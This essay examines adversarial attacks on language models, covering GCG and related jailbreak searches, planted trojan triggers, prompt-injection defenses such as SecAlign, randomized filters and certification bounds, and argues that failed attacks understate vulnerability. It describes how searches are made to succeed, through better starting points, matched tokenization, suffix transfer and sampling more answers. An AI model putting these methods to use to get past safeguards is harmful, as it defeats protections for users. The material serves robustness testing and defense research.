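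A text attack has to replace one token with another. Suppose the embeddings of the other tokens are at −1, 1 and 2. Search programs commonly estimate the effect of a swap by multiplying the slope by the distance between the two embeddings, as Maloyan, Verma and colleagues explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024).

| New token at | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −20 |
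| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 4 |

The estimates rank the tokens in the reverse of their true order. GCG uses such estimates only to choose a shortlist, then runs the model on some of the shortlisted swaps. In this example, a shortlist of two would leave out the only token that works.

An attacker could instead move freely among embeddings and round to the nearest token at the end. Starting from e = 0 and taking small steps that raise the score, the attacker reaches a score of 1.06 at e = 0.61, which counts as a success. But the nearest token is at e = 1, where the score is 0, no better than at the start.

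In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised one vector that kept a reasoning model from ever reaching an answer. On 50 maths problems, the model always ran to its limit of 4,000 tokens, compared with 2% of the time without the vector. When they replaced the vector with the nearest real token, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before the search. Adding noise or repeatedly rounding to the nearest token during the search didn't close the gap between the vector's loss and the real token's.

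The invented example is extreme, and a gradient may give better estimates for real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. But *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes current searches over prompts as close to random search. Chen and colleagues left the gradient out of their attack, partly because earlier work suggested it helped little.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked the language model Vicuna through both text and images. Two text searches made it produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. For the image attack they used Mini GPT-4, which feeds pictures to Vicuna as vectors in its embedding space, and altering the picture worked every time. The image result doesn't prove that a working text existed, because the picture's vectors may not match those of any text. The team conjectured that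 better searches would find such texts. Better searches soon succeeded at a different goal, getting the model to answer harmful requests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a search called GCG succeeded against undefended Vicuna on all 50 requests.

### Searching for inputs that were known to exist

One way to test a search is to give it a problem with a known solution. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small early language model. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what the model wrote next. They chose outputs that appeared for only about one sequence in a million. The search then had to find an input that produced the same output, and at least one such input was certain to exist.

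Of the two searches, ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%. A million random guesses would succeed about 63% of the time, but would require a million runs of the model.

These rates indicate how much a failed search should change our minds. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a working input exists, and d the share of existing inputs that the search finds. After a failure, the probability is

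$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+1-\pi}$$

If π is 50% and d is 11.1%, a failed attack lowers the probability only to 47%. If d were 99%, the probability would fall to 1%. The calculation assumes that the unknown inputs are about as hard to find as the test cases, which nobody can check directly.

ARCA and GBDA are now mainly of historical interest. A 2023 contest tested newer searches, including GCG, on a related problem. The organisers trained a language model to produce 100 outputs in response to 1,000 hidden triggers, ten for each output. They revealed all the outputs but only a fifth of the triggers. Maloyan and colleagues report that the best guesses at the other triggers scored about 0.16 out of 1 for similarity to the real ones, no better than randomly sampled sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the same contest, gives 0.17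 for the best methods and 0.14 for random guessing.

However, entrants had much less trouble finding other inputs that produced the same outputs, so the searches could break the model without revealing most of its planted weaknesses. An auditor who repairs only the weaknesses a search finds may leave many others in place.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the GPT-2 test. It studied models trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. An auditor with access to versions of each model saved during this training used them to find better starting points for GCG. Against a defense called SecAlign, ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of 50 cases on Llama 3 8B, and giving it as many steps as the auditor used helped only slightly. The auditor succeeded in up to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Evidently, working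 inputs existed that ordinary GCG missed because of its starting points.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found a similar effect. After defensive training, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes hand-picked starting points to succeed, so its failure at default settings was weak evidence of robustness.

### Mismatched tokens and random filters

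Attacks can also fail because of a fault in the test. An attack program optimises a list of tokens, but the model may receive the corresponding text and split it differently, as in the earlier example of "plan" and "plants", so it gets an input that the program never tested. Chen and colleagues made sure the tokens matched throughout. With full knowledge of the model and its defense, they attacked it using 50 harmful requests and 20-token suffixes. The table shows how often each defense withstood the attack.

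| Model | Four deterministic defenses | Random replacement | Random masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0% | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–2% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 82% | 80% | 64% |

The deterministic defenses included a filter for odd-looking text and safety reminders added to the prompt. The 2% is a single request. Chen and colleagues call the mismatch the only reason earlier attacks fell short of complete success, but they also ran the search for longer and started it from suffixes that had worked on other requests. They consider these changes minor, although starting points made a large difference in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

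A weak attack can make an undefended model look safe. With no defense, Llama 2 resisted 100% of the attacks that filled the prompt with examples, 80% of AutoDAN attacks and 48% of ordinary GCG attacks, but none of the corrected attacks.

The high figures for the randomized defenses probably reflect the same problem. A search compares prompts by their scores, and random masking changes the score from one run to the next. If a swap improves the score by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the search would need about 20,000 runs of each prompt to detect the improvement with reasonable confidence. Chen and colleagues' search didn't settle on a solution within 1,000 steps.

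They also knew of an input that the search had missed. If a short, plain sentence is added to a harmful request, the filter labels it safe despite the random masking. They conclude that such a sentence could reduce the measured 82% to zero. But the sentence is an instruction not to answer, and elsewhere they say that this makes the request harmless. If so, the filter is right to label it safe. The example shows that the search missed an easy way to change the filter's verdict, but not that an attacker could get a harmful answer this way.

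### Bounds from above and below

For one model, one perturbation set and one definition of failure, certificates and attacks bound robustness from opposite sides:

$$\text{share certified} \ \le\ \text{share truly robust} \ \le\ \text{share that survived every attack}$$

We don't know where the true share lies between the two bounds, but better attacks can lower the upper bound and better proofs can raise the lower one.

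For the randomly masked Llama 3 filter, the attack gives an upper bound of 80%. The filter masks 25% of the tokens, so it hides all 20 added tokens in only about one copy in a trillion. The masking certificate therefore guarantees nothing at this length, and the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. For Melis and colleagues' image network, which was trained for certification, the two bounds were less than one percentage point apart. The gap isn't always this wide for text, since erase-and-check gives a guarantee against suffixes of this length.

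Stronger attacks can greatly lower the upper bound on a model's robustness. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist hidden instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 96% for an adaptive search. The attackers could write any text, so certificates for one or two changed tokens provide no lower bound on robustness in this test.

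For language models, even the upper bound on robustness can be wrong. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but Rando and colleagues observe that harmful text has no formal definition. Many automatic judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, which makes a model look less robust than it is. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

Tests can also overstate robustness by checking only one answer to each attack prompt. The usual test generates that answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, but the model also assigns probabilities to many other answers. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) examined other reasonably likely answers to the same prompts and found about 1.5 times as many jailbreaks. Users normally receive randomly sampled answers, so some attacks that the usual test records as failures would sometimes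 succeed in practice.

### When real attackers face the same difficulty

Defenders can reply that an input nobody can find does no harm. Real attackers must search the same enormous set of prompts, often with less information than a researcher has. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. When their attacker knew the model but not the defense, Llama 3 with a safety reminder resisted 90 to 100% of attacks, depending on the method, while Vicuna with the same reminder resisted 26 to 94%.

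This reply is reasonable for a service that hides its model and defenses, limits the number of attempts and can tolerate an occasional failure. It is less reasonable if attackers can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87%.

Attackers can also write persuasive prompts themselves instead of using a search to optimise tokens. On a selected set of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. The whole contest had more than 500 participants, so a typical person might not do as well.

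An attacker can also avoid the search by reusing a suffix found on another model. Yang and colleagues found a suffix on one defended Llama model that also worked in 63.9% of cases on a separately released one, even though the attacker could only send prompts to the second model. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer to it at all. An attacker could also copy the auditor's advantage using only the public weights from before and after the defensive training, and succeeded in 18 of 20 cases.

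Cryptography also relies on searches being hard, but Nasr and colleagues distinguish searches that no available computer can finish from those that a cluster of graphics processors can finish in a day. Nobody has shown that finding a harmful prompt is hard in the cryptographic sense, and for SecAlign a better starting point was enough to make the search easy. A company can update a hosted model when someone discovers a better search, but it often can't update the copies of an open model that other people have downloaded and modified. Those copies therefore also have to withstand searches invented after the release.
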